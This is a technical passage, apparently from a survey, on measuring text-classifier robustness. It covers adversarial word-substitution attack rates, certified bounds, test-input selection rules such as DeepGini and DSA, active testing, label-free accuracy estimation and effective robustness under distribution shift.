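The label check cuts the rate by half or more for all five models that received copied attacks. It also moves AutoTrust from third most vulnerable to second least vulnerable, though with only 50 sentences, its differences from KEV and Bosun could be due to chance. The check may remove too much, since a text that confuses either of the two language models might still be clear to a person.

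The search for adversarial edits targeted Jev, so Jev's higher success rate for those edits doesn't show that it is the weakest model. A fair ranking would need either a separate search on each model or edits found by searching on a model outside the comparison.

These rates also count a sentence as fooled if any of several altered versions worked. Across all their tasks, Lan and colleagues had 10,093 altered texts for 1,332 originals, or between seven and eight each. If each of eight versions independently had a 10% chance of working, the rate per sentence would be 57%. Lan and colleagues also reran clean texts to see how many answers changed without any edit.

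For a later test on 30 models, they selected 141 altered texts, favouring those that had fooled several of the first six models. The lowest error rate per version was 11.4%, for GLiNER2.5-Decide-340M. Because of the selection, these rates are a poor measure of how often an ordinary attack would succeed.

Guo and colleagues ran new searches for adversarial edits on three older language models. With 200 queries per text, the label-only attacks fooled LLaMA-2 on 63% of Yelp reviews, Vicuna on 75% and a version of GPT-4o-mini on 51%. Even their own attack, which changed the fewest words, altered 22% of the words in the texts that fooled GPT-4o-mini, so the correct labels of some texts may have changed too. In *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), where a language model writes the adversarial text, success depended heavily on that model's ability. Measured success rates can therefore go out of date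 as attackers get better models, even if the classifier stays the same.

### Failed attacks and guarantees

A successful attack shows that the classifier errs on at least one permitted version of a review, but an attack can also fail when such a version exists. In Guo and colleagues' test, TextFooler failed on 160 of the 268 reviews with 400 queries, but succeeded on 93 more with 1,000. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper limit on accuracy against the worst permitted edit.

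A defence can also work against older attacks but fail against a new one. *SEP-Attack* (2026) attacked a version of BERT protected by a defence called SHIELD, using adversarial examples built on other models. The classifier's clean accuracy on IMDb was 88.0%, and the attack's success rate was 97.9%, which would leave about 2% of all reviews correctly classified. The paper reports this as an improvement of 60.1% over earlier attacks, so anyone who had tested SHIELD only against those would have greatly overestimated its robustness.

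Checking every permitted version of a review isn't possible. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019), Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues allowed up to eight substitutes per word, which gave the median IMDb review 10³¹ versions. They used interval bound propagation, which calculates a range that must contain the classifier's output for every version.

A very simple classifier might add up word scores and answer "negative" if the total is below zero. If the substitutes for "dull" score between −2.1 and −0.5, those for "angry" score between −1.5 and −0.8, and the rest of the review adds between 0.3 and 0.9, the highest possible total is −0.5 − 0.8 + 0.9 = −0.4, so no combination of substitutes can make the review positive. In a neural network, the program calculates such ranges layer by layer. The ranges can become much too wide, so the program may fail to certify a review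 that is in fact safe.

The share of reviews that the program certifies is therefore a lower limit on accuracy against the worst permitted edit. Jia and colleagues gave both limits for 1,000 IMDb reviews, using a genetic algorithm as the attack. These are the results for their convolutional network, the type that did best:

| Training | Certified accuracy (lower limit) | Accuracy under attack (upper limit) |
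|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.1% | 7.9% |
| With randomly altered copies of the reviews | 0.3% | 35.2% |
| Certified training | 74.2% | 75.0% |

Certified training minimises the network's worst possible error within the calculated range. The upper and lower bounds on that network's true worst-case accuracy are less than one point apart. For the network trained on random alterations, the true figure could be anywhere between 0.3% and 35.2%, so the 35% accuracy measured under attack may owe more to a weak attack than to the training.

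Obtaining the guarantee lowered clean accuracy from 89% to 81%. The guarantee also covers only substitutions from the list, not typos, added words or most of IMDb-C's wrong autocompletions, so a classifier with 74% certified accuracy could still do badly on IMDb-C.

Papers sometimes use the word "certified" more loosely. Bouri and colleagues describe a score of 90.7% on a question-classification dataset as certified accuracy, but in their results it is the score under the PSO attack. It is therefore an upper limit, and it covers only questions the network had already classified correctly.

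Large language models are too big for most interval methods, and their weights may be secret. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses randomised smoothing, which needs only the model's answers. In its basic form, a program hides random words in many copies of a text, has the model label each copy, and takes the majority label. Suppose each copy shows four words of a 20-word review. An attacker who changes one word can affect only the 20% of copies (4/20) that show it. If the model labels more than 70% of the copies "negative", changing one word can't overturn the majority. With two changed words, 36.8% of copies show at least one of them, so the majority has to exceed 86.8%. With three, 50.9% of copies are affected, so even a unanimous result could be overturned.

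This guarantee holds only with a stated probability, because the program estimates the vote from a sample of copies. It applies to the majority vote, not to a single answer from the model. CluCERT fills the hidden places with similar words and adds a factor for how stable the meaning is, so its guarantee also depends on that factor.

### Attack results beside corrupted accuracy

Accuracy under attack can be compared with corrupted accuracy when both are measured on the same classifier and the same reviews, including those it misclassified before any edits. The comparison is most informative when both kinds of edit also use the same list of substitutes and change the same number of words. Suppose a classifier scores 90% on clean reviews, 86% when a program picks the words and substitutes at random, and 25% when an attack picks them. Replacing words at random lowers accuracy by 4 points, and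 choosing the replacements to fool the classifier lowers it by another 61. Comparing IMDb-C's random edits with TextFooler's attack would not separate these two effects, because the edits themselves would differ.

Attack success rate and corrupted accuracy should not appear in the same column, since a high value is bad for the first and good for the second. The formula also can't convert corrupted accuracy into a success rate, because an attack skips reviews that the classifier already gets wrong, while random corruption sometimes corrects a wrong answer. The IMDb-C transformer's accuracy falls from 87% to 75% at severity 0.5, a net loss of 13.8% of its correct answers. If corruption also corrected the classifier's answers on 3% of all reviews, it must have made right answers wrong on 15% of all reviews, which is 17.2% of the answers that were originally correct.

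Averaging the two accuracies into one robustness score also makes little sense, because the right weights depend on who writes the text. A company that sorts ordinary customer reviews mainly needs to know the accuracy on corrupted text at a realistic severity. A company that filters fake reviews faces writers who can rephrase a text until it gets through, so it needs to measure accuracy under attack, with a query limit that matches the number of attempts its website allows.

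## Estimating accuracy and choosing test inputs with few labels

Unlike the texts in a corruption benchmark, the reviews a company receives from its customers have no labels. The company can classify a million of them in an afternoon, but if it can pay people to label only 200, it has to choose which ones.

### Three aims and the main selection rules

The best inputs to label depend on what the labels are for. Developers may want to find errors to study, estimate the classifier's accuracy on all the incoming text, or find reviews that will improve the classifier when it trains on them. The first two aims conflict, because a sample chosen to be full of errors makes the classifier look much less accurate than it is.

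A test selection metric is a rule for choosing inputs before anyone has labelled them. The main kinds are:

- Random choice, which gives every review the same chance.
- Uncertainty scores, which use the probability p_c that the classifier gives to each class c. DeepGini is 1 − Σ p_c², and entropy is −Σ p_c ln p_c. Both are highest when all the classes are equally probable.
- Surprise adequacy, which compares the network's internal activations for a review with those for the training reviews. The likelihood-based version, LSA, measures how rare the activations are. The distance-based version, DSA, finds the nearest training review in the predicted class, then divides the distance to it by the distance from that training review to the nearest one in another class.
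- Neuron coverage, which favours reviews that strongly activate many of the network's units.
- Diversity, which looks for a set of reviews that differ from one another. Geometric diversity and standard deviation are two ways to measure this.

### Results on IMDb-C

Zhang and colleagues compared 15 such rules on image, text and Android datasets, with budgets of 50, 100, 150 and 200 labels. They averaged the results over the four budgets, whose mean is 125 labels.

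Two of their column headings are easy to misread. "AE%" is absolute error, the gap in percentage points between accuracy on the chosen sample and accuracy on the whole test set, though other papers use "AE" for adversarial examples. "Acc.%" is the change in accuracy after retraining on the chosen reviews, so an entry of 3.28 means a gain of 3.28 points. The table gives the IMDb-C results for ten of the rules under plainer headings.

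| Rule | Errors found | Groups of errors | Absolute error, in points | Gain from retraining, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 34.75 | 4.5 | 2.87 | 6.14 |
| Geometric diversity | 34.00 | 3.5 | 2.37 | 6.39 |
| Standard deviation | 32.75 | 3.75 | 3.17 | 5.35 |
| DeepReduce | 36.75 | 5.0 | 2.42 | 7.24 |
| DeepGini | 61.25 | 2.0 | 22.46 | 5.98 |
| Entropy | 61.25 | 3.0 | 22.46 | 6.31 |
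| LSA | 72.25 | 5.5 | 35.67 | 6.73 |
| DSA | 120.75 | 2.0 | 70.25 | 3.28 |
| Neuron coverage | 0.75 | 0.0 | 26.45 | 7.03 |
| DAT | 47.75 | 10.0 | 11.21 | 6.00 |

DSA is the best rule here for finding errors and the worst for estimating accuracy. The classifier misclassified almost 97% of the reviews DSA chose, so its accuracy was about 3% on that sample, compared with above 70% on the whole set. Neuron coverage chose almost no misclassified reviews, so its sample would have made the classifier look nearly perfect.

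The classifier was wrong on about half of the reviews that DeepGini and entropy chose, which may be close to the most these methods can achieve with two classes. They choose the reviews the classifier is least certain about, those with a predicted probability near 50%. If its probabilities are accurate, it gets about half of those reviews wrong.

Finding more errors doesn't always teach developers more, since many errors may have the same cause. Zhang and colleagues therefore grouped errors with similar features and treated each group as one fault. DSA found 121 errors, which fell into two groups on average. DAT, which mixes familiar inputs the model is uncertain about with randomly chosen unfamiliar ones, found 48 errors, which fell into ten groups.

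### How far off a random sample should be

The absolute errors of random choice and the two diversity rules are close together, and sampling theory shows how close they should be by chance. A random sample's average absolute error is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times its standard error. At 75% accuracy this gives:

| Labels | Standard error, in points | Expected absolute error, in points |
|---|---|---|
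| 50 | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 4.3 | 3.5 |
| 150 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| 200 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| Average | – | 3.4 |

Random choice's published figure of 2.87 is therefore slightly better than expected. So are geometric diversity's 2.37 and standard deviation's 3.17.

Zhang and colleagues ran each of these three rules three times per budget, so each figure averages 12 absolute errors. If those errors are independent, the standard deviation is about 0.8 points for each average and about 1.1 points for the difference between two averages. The gap of 0.8 points between 2.37 and 3.17 could therefore easily be due to chance. If the two rules really differ by 0.8 points, a study would need about 45 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

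DeepReduce's 2.42 is even less reliable. Zhang and colleagues ran this rule only once per budget because it always makes the same choice. Its estimate was off by 15.33 points on the clean IMDb reviews and by 40.58 on a version with 80% negative reviews, so its good result on IMDb-C was probably luck.

Across all 22 classification tests, random choice had the lowest average error, at 1.97 points, compared with 2.16 for standard deviation and 2.19 for geometric diversity. Zhang and colleagues recommend diverse samples for estimating accuracy, but they count random choice among the rules that produce them. Their results give little reason to prefer standard deviation or geometric diversity over random choice at these budgets. Random choice is also almost instant, while the other two each took more than two minutes on average to choose 200 inputs from all the versions of a dataset.

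The evidence for choosing diverse inputs is stronger with larger samples. On clean IMDb reviews with 500 to 1,000 labels, the average error was 0.44 points for selection by geometric diversity, 0.68 for selection by standard deviation and 1.29 for random selection. At the classifier's published accuracy of 87.57%, random samples should in theory give an average error of about 1.0 points, with a standard deviation of 0.2. That would make the result for geometric diversity hard to explain by chance. But if each larger sample contained the smaller ones, the errors would not be independent, and the standard deviation could be more than twice as large.

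*Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses root mean squared error for samples of 200 inputs to language models for code. This measure gives more weight to large misses than absolute error does, so the two can't be compared directly. For random samples, root mean squared error is about 1.25 times the absolute error, so a root mean squared error of 3.1 points and an absolute error of 2.4 points describe about equally good estimates.

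### APFD and the search for errors

A rule that ranks the whole test set needs a score for the ranking. The usual one is the average percentage of faults detected, or APFD. For N inputs with M errors at positions TF₁ to TF_M,

APFD = 1 − (TF₁ + … + TF_M)/(NM) + 1/(2N).

Suppose a list of ten reviews has errors at positions 1, 2 and 5. The positions add up to 8, so APFD is 1 − 8/30 + 1/20 = 78%. Random order gives 50% on average. A perfect order gives 1 − M/(2N), which is 85% here, so the highest possible score depends on the number of errors.

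On IMDb, Weiss and Tonella report an APFD of 73.5% for DeepGini on clean reviews and 68.9% on the mixture of clean and corrupted ones. In the mixture, the average misclassified review therefore came about 31% of the way down DeepGini's ranking, compared with 50% in random order.

In one version, neuron coverage had APFDs of 26.5% and 30.8%, well below random order. Reversing a list turns an APFD of A into 1 − A, so labelling the reviews with the *lowest* coverage first would have scored 73.5% and 69.2%, about the same as DeepGini. Apparently this transformer activated more units on reviews it classified confidently, which would also explain why selecting inputs by neuron coverage found almost no errors in Zhang and colleagues' test.

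The two studies disagree about DSA. Weiss and Tonella found it worse than DeepGini on IMDb, with an APFD of 66.2% on clean reviews and 65.2% on the mixture. Both results could be right, because APFD covers the whole ranking and Zhang and colleagues looked only at the first 200 of 25,000 reviews. DSA might be excellent at the top of the list and mediocre further down.

Even so, a hit rate of 97% is surprisingly high. With two classes, anyone who knew that the classifier was wrong about 97% of certain reviews could correct most of its answers by reversing them. DSA's hit rate was also 95% on clean IMDb reviews, where only about 12% of the same classifier's answers were wrong. Measuring distances with the reviews' true labels instead of the predicted ones would produce such figures. Zhang and colleagues have published their code, so anyone who plans to rely on DSA can check which labels it uses.

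*AdaStop* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes to stop labelling when the estimated rate of new errors falls below c/v, where c is the cost of a label and v is the value of finding an error. In its experiments, this rule found 65% to 84% of the errors with 9% to 31% of the labelling budget. If a label costs $1 and an error is worth $10, the threshold is 10%, and a tester who labels IMDb-C reviews in random order would never stop, because about a quarter of the classifier's answers are wrong. If an error is worth only $2, the threshold is 50%, and it would hardly be worth starting to label, even in DeepGini's order.

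### Four scores that give the same order

Besides DeepGini and entropy, two simpler scores are common: 1 minus the highest probability, and 1 minus the margin (the difference between the two highest probabilities). With two classes, all four scores rank the reviews in the same order.

Let p be the probability of the predicted class, which is at least 0.5. The other class has probability 1 − p, so the scores are:

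- DeepGini: 1 − p² − (1 − p)² = 2p(1 − p);
- maximum probability: 1 − p;
- margin: 1 − (p − (1 − p)) = 2(1 − p);
- entropy: −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

Each of these falls steadily as p rises from 0.5 to 1, so the review with the lowest p always comes first, even though the values differ.

| p | DeepGini | Maximum probability | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.495 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.688 |
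| 0.80 | 0.320 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.500 |
| 0.95 | 0.095 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.199 |

With three classes, the scores can rank texts differently. Suppose one text has probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and another has 0.45, 0.275 and 0.275. The margin score ranks the first text higher because its top two classes are almost tied, while the other three scores rank the second text higher.

Published results agree with the algebra. In Weiss and Tonella's experiments, all four scores have an APFD of 73.52% on clean IMDb reviews and 68.93% on the mixture. On their clothing pictures, which have ten classes, the APFDs range from 86.03% to 86.42%. So an IMDb experiment can't show that DeepGini is better or worse than the other three, and comparing all four on a two-class task amounts to testing one method.

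The equivalence also provides a measure of noise. DeepGini and entropy chose the same IMDb-C reviews in Zhang and colleagues' test, as their identical error counts and absolute errors suggest. Yet their retraining gains differ (5.98 and 6.31 points), as do the average numbers of groups their errors form (2.0 and 3.0). These gaps can only come from randomness in retraining and grouping. On other versions of IMDb, the gap in retraining gain ranges from 0.07 to 1.25 points. On one of the Android datasets, which also has two classes, it is 2.26 points (5.71 against 3.45).

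Weiss and Tonella's results support this reading. Averaged over 100 models, retraining on inputs chosen by the same four scores gains 0.31 to 0.38 points more than retraining on randomly chosen inputs on the IMDb mixture, and 0.17 to 0.29 points more on clean reviews. The spread among these averages implies that a single retraining varies by about 0.3 to 0.5 points. Chance would then typically produce gaps of 0.2 to 0.4 points between averages of only four retrainings, like the gap on IMDb-C.

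Most of the retraining results in the IMDb-C table therefore can't be used to rank the rules. Except for DSA, all 15 rules gained between 5.35 and 7.24 points. DSA gained only 3.28 points, which looks like a real weakness.

The chosen reviews may also account for only part of the gains. On clean text, adding randomly chosen reviews raised the accuracy of one recurrent network by 4.85 points and lowered that of a similar one by 1.02. An average of 125 more reviews of the same kind should have little effect on a network already trained on 25,000, so the further training itself probably caused much of the change. Retraining without new reviews would show how much. Weiss and Tonella compared each rule with random choice, which is a better control. Randomly chosen reviews improved accuracy on the IMDb mixture by 1.17 points, and the best rule in their main results improved it by only 0.48 points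 more.

A researcher should check for ties before treating a gap between two equivalent scores as noise. If many reviews have exactly the same probability, their order depends on how the program sorts them, so the two scores may select different reviews. Three of Zhang and colleagues' Android results show small differences of this kind, such as 40.75 errors for DeepGini and 39.25 for entropy, possibly because of duplicate apps.

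Ties are much more common when a language model states its confidence in words. Hu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Fault Detection for Large Language Models*, asked models to give a number between 0 and 1 for whether two pieces of code did the same thing. They divided the confidence range into 30 intervals, and GPT-3.5's answers fell into only four of them. For GPT-4, the share of errors found, averaged over several budgets, differed between the scores that should have been equivalent. It was 0.68 for DeepGini and margin, 0.65 for entropy and 0.54 for maximum probability.

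Hu and colleagues then averaged the model's confidence over ten slightly altered prompts, which should break most ties. DeepGini and maximum probability now gave the same result, 0.76, but margin fell to 0.51. A gap that large seems more likely to come from a mistake in the program or the table than from ties. When many scores are tied, the safest procedure is to shuffle the tied inputs many times and report the average result.

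### Do adversarial test sets favour uncertainty scores?

Weiss and Tonella avoided adversarial test sets because they thought these favoured DeepGini and similar scores. A typical attack stops as soon as the wrong class becomes the most probable, so the right class is still almost as probable and the input looks uncertain. In the attack example in the previous section, replacing "angry" with "cross" left "negative" with a probability of 41%. This gives a DeepGini score of 2 × 0.59 × 0.41 = 0.48, close to the maximum of 0.5 for two classes.

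As evidence, they point out that DeepGini's APFD on MNIST was over 98% in the original study, which used adversarial images, but 87.8% on their own mixture of clean and corrupted digits. Part of this difference probably comes from the scoring, because *DeepGini* (2019) rescales APFD so that the worst possible order scores 0 and the best scores 1. It lists 10,000 original and 39,854 adversarial images for one of its networks. If every adversarial image in such a mixture were an error, APFD could not exceed about 60% without rescaling.

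Weiss and Tonella don't mention rescaling. The classifier's accuracy on their digits was 93.68%, so the possible scores ran from 3.2% to 96.8%. Rescaling would change 87.8% to (87.8 − 3.2)/(96.8 − 3.2) = 90%. The gap would then be about eight points instead of more than ten. The rescaled score is the chance that a randomly chosen error comes before a randomly chosen correct answer.

Li and colleagues tested more broadly, using corrupted and adversarial versions of six datasets. The table gives APFD in percent for DeepGini, one surprise rule (a per-class measure based on Mahalanobis distance), and one form of neuron coverage.

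| Dataset | DeepGini, corrupted | DeepGini, adversarial | Surprise, corrupted | Surprise, adversarial | Coverage, corrupted | Coverage, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 73.2 | 75.8 | 56.6 | 52.7 | 42.7 | 42.7 |
| DBPedia | 80.7 | 82.7 | 51.3 | 50.5 | 28.8 | 25.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 54.8 | 51.6 | 50.0 | 51.5 | 52.2 | 63.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 70.1 | 49.6 | 50.7 | 51.8 | 48.2 | 54.9 |
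| SVHN (house numbers) | 87.8 | 50.3 | 51.5 | 50.6 | 69.4 | 69.4 |
| ImageNet-100 | 86.0 | 84.3 | 55.7 | 54.6 | 66.7 | 67.1 |

On the two text datasets, DeepGini scores two to three points higher on adversarial inputs, and its lead over the surprise rule grows by about seven points on AG News and three on DBPedia. This fits Weiss and Tonella's argument, though the effect is small. On all four image datasets, DeepGini scores lower on adversarial inputs, and on three of them it does no better than shuffling and worse than neuron coverage.

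The difference probably comes from how the attacks work. TextFooler and PWWS, which Li and colleagues used for text, stop once the predicted label changes. Several of their image attacks, including FGSM and PGD, push the image as far towards an error as a fixed limit allows, which can leave the classifier confidently wrong. The choice of attack can therefore make uncertainty scores look better or worse, so a paper that uses an adversarial test set should report the attack and its stopping rule.

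A difference of two or three points could also come from the number of errors. If a ranking puts a random error ahead of a random correct answer 80% of the time, its APFD is 74% when a fifth of the inputs are errors and 68% when two fifths are. Li and colleagues' APFD results don't include the error rate of each set, so the text comparison supports the argument only weakly.

### Correcting for an uneven choice

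A tester can favour inputs that the classifier is likely to get wrong without biasing the estimate of accuracy, as long as the calculation corrects for that choice. Suppose a company has 10,000 reviews. The classifier is uncertain about 2,000 of them and gets 45% of those wrong. It is confident about the other 8,000 and gets 10% of those wrong, so its overall error rate is 0.2 × 45% + 0.8 × 10% = 17%. If a tester labelled only uncertain reviews, the estimate would be 45%. To get 17% on average, the tester could label some reviews from each group and weight the two error rates by 0.2 and 0.8.

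The tester still has to decide how many inputs to label in each group. Neyman allocation, a standard rule in survey statistics, makes each number proportional to the size of the group times the standard deviation of the results within it. The standard deviations here are √(0.45 × 0.55) = 0.50 and √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.30. Of 200 labels, about 59 go to the uncertain group and 141 to the confident one. The standard error is 2.4 points, compared with 2.7 for a simple random sample of 200. Stratifying this way would match the random sample's precision with 163 labels, 18% fewer. In practice the error rates in each group are unknown, so the tester has to guess them first.

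Machine-learning researchers call this approach active testing, after *Active Testing* (2021), which derived rules for choosing inputs that make the corrected estimate as precise as possible. The computation required long made the method hard to use on large language models. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) found that a smaller model with a few examples in its prompt can guide the choice of inputs. The smaller model needs no updating as labels come in, and the larger model doesn't have to process the inputs before the tester chooses among them. The paper also provides a way to estimate the error of the accuracy estimate from a single run, which the tester needs because there is no full set of labels to compare with.

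*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) uses another model's uncertainty to structure the sampling, and needs only ordinary API access to the tested model. It reports that the method needs 22.9% fewer labels on average for the same precision, a saving similar to that in the invented example. With 70 labels, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to 28%, which makes the typical error up to about 15% smaller. A company that can afford 200 labels would benefit somewhat, but a simple random sample is much easier to carry out and explain.

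A lack of weighting may also explain a poor result in Zhang and colleagues' study, where DeepEST, a selection rule meant for estimating accuracy, was off by 22.8 points on IMDb-C. DeepEST deliberately selects many inputs the classifier is likely to get wrong, so testers must weight the results afterwards to estimate accuracy. Zhang and colleagues define the estimate as accuracy on the selected set and mention no weights. If they used none, their result is weak evidence of how well the full method works.

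### Estimating accuracy without labels

The simplest estimate without labels is the classifier's average confidence. If a classifier correctly labels 80% of the reviews on which its confidence is 80%, and likewise at every other level, its average confidence equals its accuracy. Many models are not that well calibrated. In Hu and colleagues' test on pairs of programs, DeepSeekCoder had an average confidence of 94.6% and an accuracy of 69.4%. Corruption can make the problem worse, since a wrong but real word may cause a classifier to make a confident mistake.

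Chen, Goel and colleagues (2022), in *Mandoline*, combine labelled reviews from a familiar source with unlabelled ones from the new source. The user writes rules that sort reviews into groups, or slices, such as reviews that contain "not" or reviews about which the classifier is uncertain. The program compares how common each slice is in the two sources and reweights the labelled reviews to match the new one:

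estimated accuracy = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) × [f(xᵢ) = yᵢ],

where the bracket is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and w(x) is the frequency of the review's slice in the new source divided by its frequency in the old.

Suppose the classifier is confident about 80% of clean reviews and labels 94% of those correctly. It is uncertain about the other 20% and labels 60% of those correctly, so its overall accuracy is 87.2%. On incoming corrupted reviews, it is confident about only 60%. Each confident clean review therefore gets a weight of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, and each uncertain one gets a weight of 0.4/0.2 = 2. The estimated accuracy on the corrupted reviews is 0.6 × 94% + 0.4 × 60% = 80.4%.

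This works only if accuracy within each slice stays the same. If corruption lowers it to 88% for confident reviews and 58% for uncertain ones, the true accuracy is 76%, and the estimate is more than four points too high. Detecting this error requires labels. The method also assumes that the correct label for a given text doesn't change between sources, so edits that reverse a review's sentiment would add to the error.

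Chen and colleagues tested three IMDb classifiers on other collections of text, using slices based only on the classifier's uncertainty.

| New source | Average error of the estimate, in points | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon product reviews | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| IMDb reviews that people edited to reverse their sentiment | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| Yelp business reviews | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| Twitter messages (Sentiment140) | 4.7 | 5.6 |

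These are good results for a method that needs no new labels, especially on the Twitter messages, where accuracy fell by up to 23 points. But if accuracy on Yelp is between 75% and 90%, a random sample of 40 to 80 labelled reviews would estimate it with the same average error as Mandoline, and would also provide a margin of error.

None of these sources is a corruption benchmark, but the closest test uses photographs of faces, 1% of them blurred in the labelled set and 30% in the new one. Given a slice for blur, Mandoline's estimate was within 0.16 points of the true accuracy on average. It could measure accuracy on blurred photographs because the labelled set contained some. For typing errors, the equivalent would be a labelled set with some misspelled reviews and a slice for words that aren't in a dictionary. That slice would miss most of IMDb-C's edits because they produce real words.

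The choice of slices can greatly affect the error. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests on natural language inference, the average error was 16.9 points with a single slice, 5.9 after they added several more, and 0.6 after they also included the output of a program trained to tell the two sources apart. They could measure this improvement because they had labels for the new source, but a company without labels wouldn't know whether its own slices gave an error near 16.9 points or 0.6.

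More unlabelled text doesn't solve this problem. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a related limit for classifiers that return a set of possible labels. If the shift can be of any kind, unlabelled inputs can show what the new text looks like but not how its labels arose. The same reasoning applies to accuracy. Suppose two companies both receive the sentence "The ending is terrific", but only the first company's customers meant it, while at the second a phone wrongly changed "terrible" to "terrific". A classifier that answers "positive" is right at the first company and wrong at the second, but any method that estimates accuracy from the text alone must give both companies the same estimate. Guarantees are possible under an assumption that links the old and new data, such as covariate shift or label shift, but checking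 that assumption requires labels from the new source.

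## Judging whether corrupted accuracy predicts accuracy on real text from elsewhere

A company that sells kettles may have to choose between classifiers whose only published scores are on film reviews. It would like to know whether the classifier that does best on IMDb-C will also do best on its customers' reviews. A correlation between the two scores wouldn't be enough to show that corrupting the film reviews helps with this choice, because better classifiers tend to do better on every test. Accuracy on the uncorrupted reviews might predict the ranking just as well.

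### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separate the two by asking how much accuracy a model has under shift beyond what its clean accuracy would predict. They call the excess effective robustness. For a model f it is

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is clean accuracy, acc₂ is accuracy under shift, and β is a line fitted to the results of many ordinary models.

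Suppose four ordinary sentiment classifiers score 80, 84, 88 and 92% on film reviews and 71, 74, 80 and 85% on product reviews. The best-fitting line is β(x) = 77.5 + 1.2(x − 86). Three new classifiers then give these results:

| Classifier | Film reviews | Product reviews | Predicted by the line | Effective robustness, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 82% | 76% | 72.7% | +3.3 |
| Q | 90% | 84% | 82.3% | +1.7 |
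| R | 93% | 85.5% | 85.9% | −0.4 |

The kettle company should still buy R because it gets the most product reviews right. Effective robustness is more useful to a researcher, who might find out what makes P unusual and apply it to a better classifier.

A technique can also raise effective robustness by lowering clean accuracy more than shifted accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore also measure relative robustness, which is the model's accuracy under shift minus that of the same model without the technique. On one set of video frames, image classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points but an average relative robustness of −8.5 points, so on average they were less accurate on the frames than ordinary versions of the same networks.

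The example above fits the line to plain percentages. Taori and colleagues convert each accuracy a to its logit, ln(a/(1 − a)), before fitting the line, which stretches the scale near 100%. An improvement from 98% to 99% then counts as much as one from 80% to 89%, since each roughly halves the number of errors. A straight line usually fits better on this scale when the models range from poor to excellent.

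### Evidence from images

Taori and colleagues tested Hendrycks and Dietterich's claim that gains on ImageNet-C indicate general robustness. They evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. The synthetic conditions included adversarial attacks and 38 kinds of corruption. The natural conditions used unmodified images, such as those in ImageNetV2, a new test set collected by repeating the procedure used for the original.

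For the 78 models with ordinary training, clean accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly, with an r² of 1.00 after rounding. Among the other models, effective robustness to corruption had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so it accounts for about 6% of the variation. Several models were much better on corrupted images than their clean accuracy predicted, by up to about 20 points, but gained little or nothing on ImageNetV2's new photographs.

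Accuracy on some single corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, was a better predictor of which models would do well under natural dataset shifts than average accuracy across all corruptions. But training a model on brightness changes or blur did not make it substantially more robust to those shifts.

Training on much more data helped most, though the gains were small and inconsistent. One network trained on 11,000 categories of image had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, while another trained on 300 million images had −0.23. ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions, was a clear exception to the lack of transfer. On it, a model trained with two kinds of artificial image alteration had an effective robustness of 11.2 points. Whether synthetic robustness carries over seems to depend on how the new pictures differ from the old ones.

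Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, tried to find corruptions that better predict robustness to natural shifts. They started with 40 corruptions and measured how much each pair overlaps, meaning how much training on one protects against the other. Suppose a network trained on neither noise nor blur keeps 40% of its clean accuracy under noise and 50% under blur. Training on noise raises these figures to 80% and 60%, while training on blur raises them to 50% and 90%. Under blur, noise training adds 10 points and blur training adds 40, so noise training gives a quarter of the protection. Under noise, blur training likewise adds 10 points to noise training's 40. The overlap score is the average of the two fractions, 0.25.

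Laugros and colleagues used a clustering program to group corruptions with similar overlap scores, which sorted the 40 corruptions into six categories, including blurs, lighting changes and colour distortions. They then drew thousands of random selections of corruptions from these categories. For each selection, they correlated 21 models' accuracy losses on the selected corruptions with the same models' losses on five natural test sets.

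| Corruptions in the selection | Categories covered | Mean correlation with natural shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0.668 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.694 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.716 |
| 12 | 4 | 0.720 |
| 12 | 6 | 0.740 |
| 18 | 6 | 0.748 |

Covering more categories raised the correlation even when the number of corruptions stayed the same. Balance also mattered. With 12 corruptions, the correlation fell from 0.740 to as low as 0.680 when some categories had many more corruptions than others. ImageNet-C and a related benchmark, ImageNet-P, had mean correlations of 0.702 and 0.650. The improvement over ImageNet-C is modest for a sample of 21 models. With so few, a correlation of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.11, although using the same models for both benchmarks cancels some of that uncertainty.

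These correlations are far higher than Taori and colleagues' 0.24, but they measure a different quantity. Both older benchmarks had correlations above 0.85 on ImageNetV2 in Laugros and colleagues' test because it compares raw losses of accuracy. For example, three networks could have clean accuracies of 70, 80 and 90%, corrupted accuracies of 40, 55 and 70%, and accuracies on new photographs of 55, 68 and 81%. Their losses would be 30, 25 and 20 points under corruption and 15, 12 and 9 points on the new photographs, which correlate perfectly. But corrupted accuracy and accuracy on new photographs each follow a straight line when plotted against clean accuracy, so every network has an effective robustness of zero and the corrupted images add nothing to what clean accuracy predicts.

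Laugros and colleagues say their models had comparable clean accuracy, but the models range from a small ResNet-18 to a large network trained on extra images. Differences in the models' general quality probably explain much of the gap between the two studies' results.

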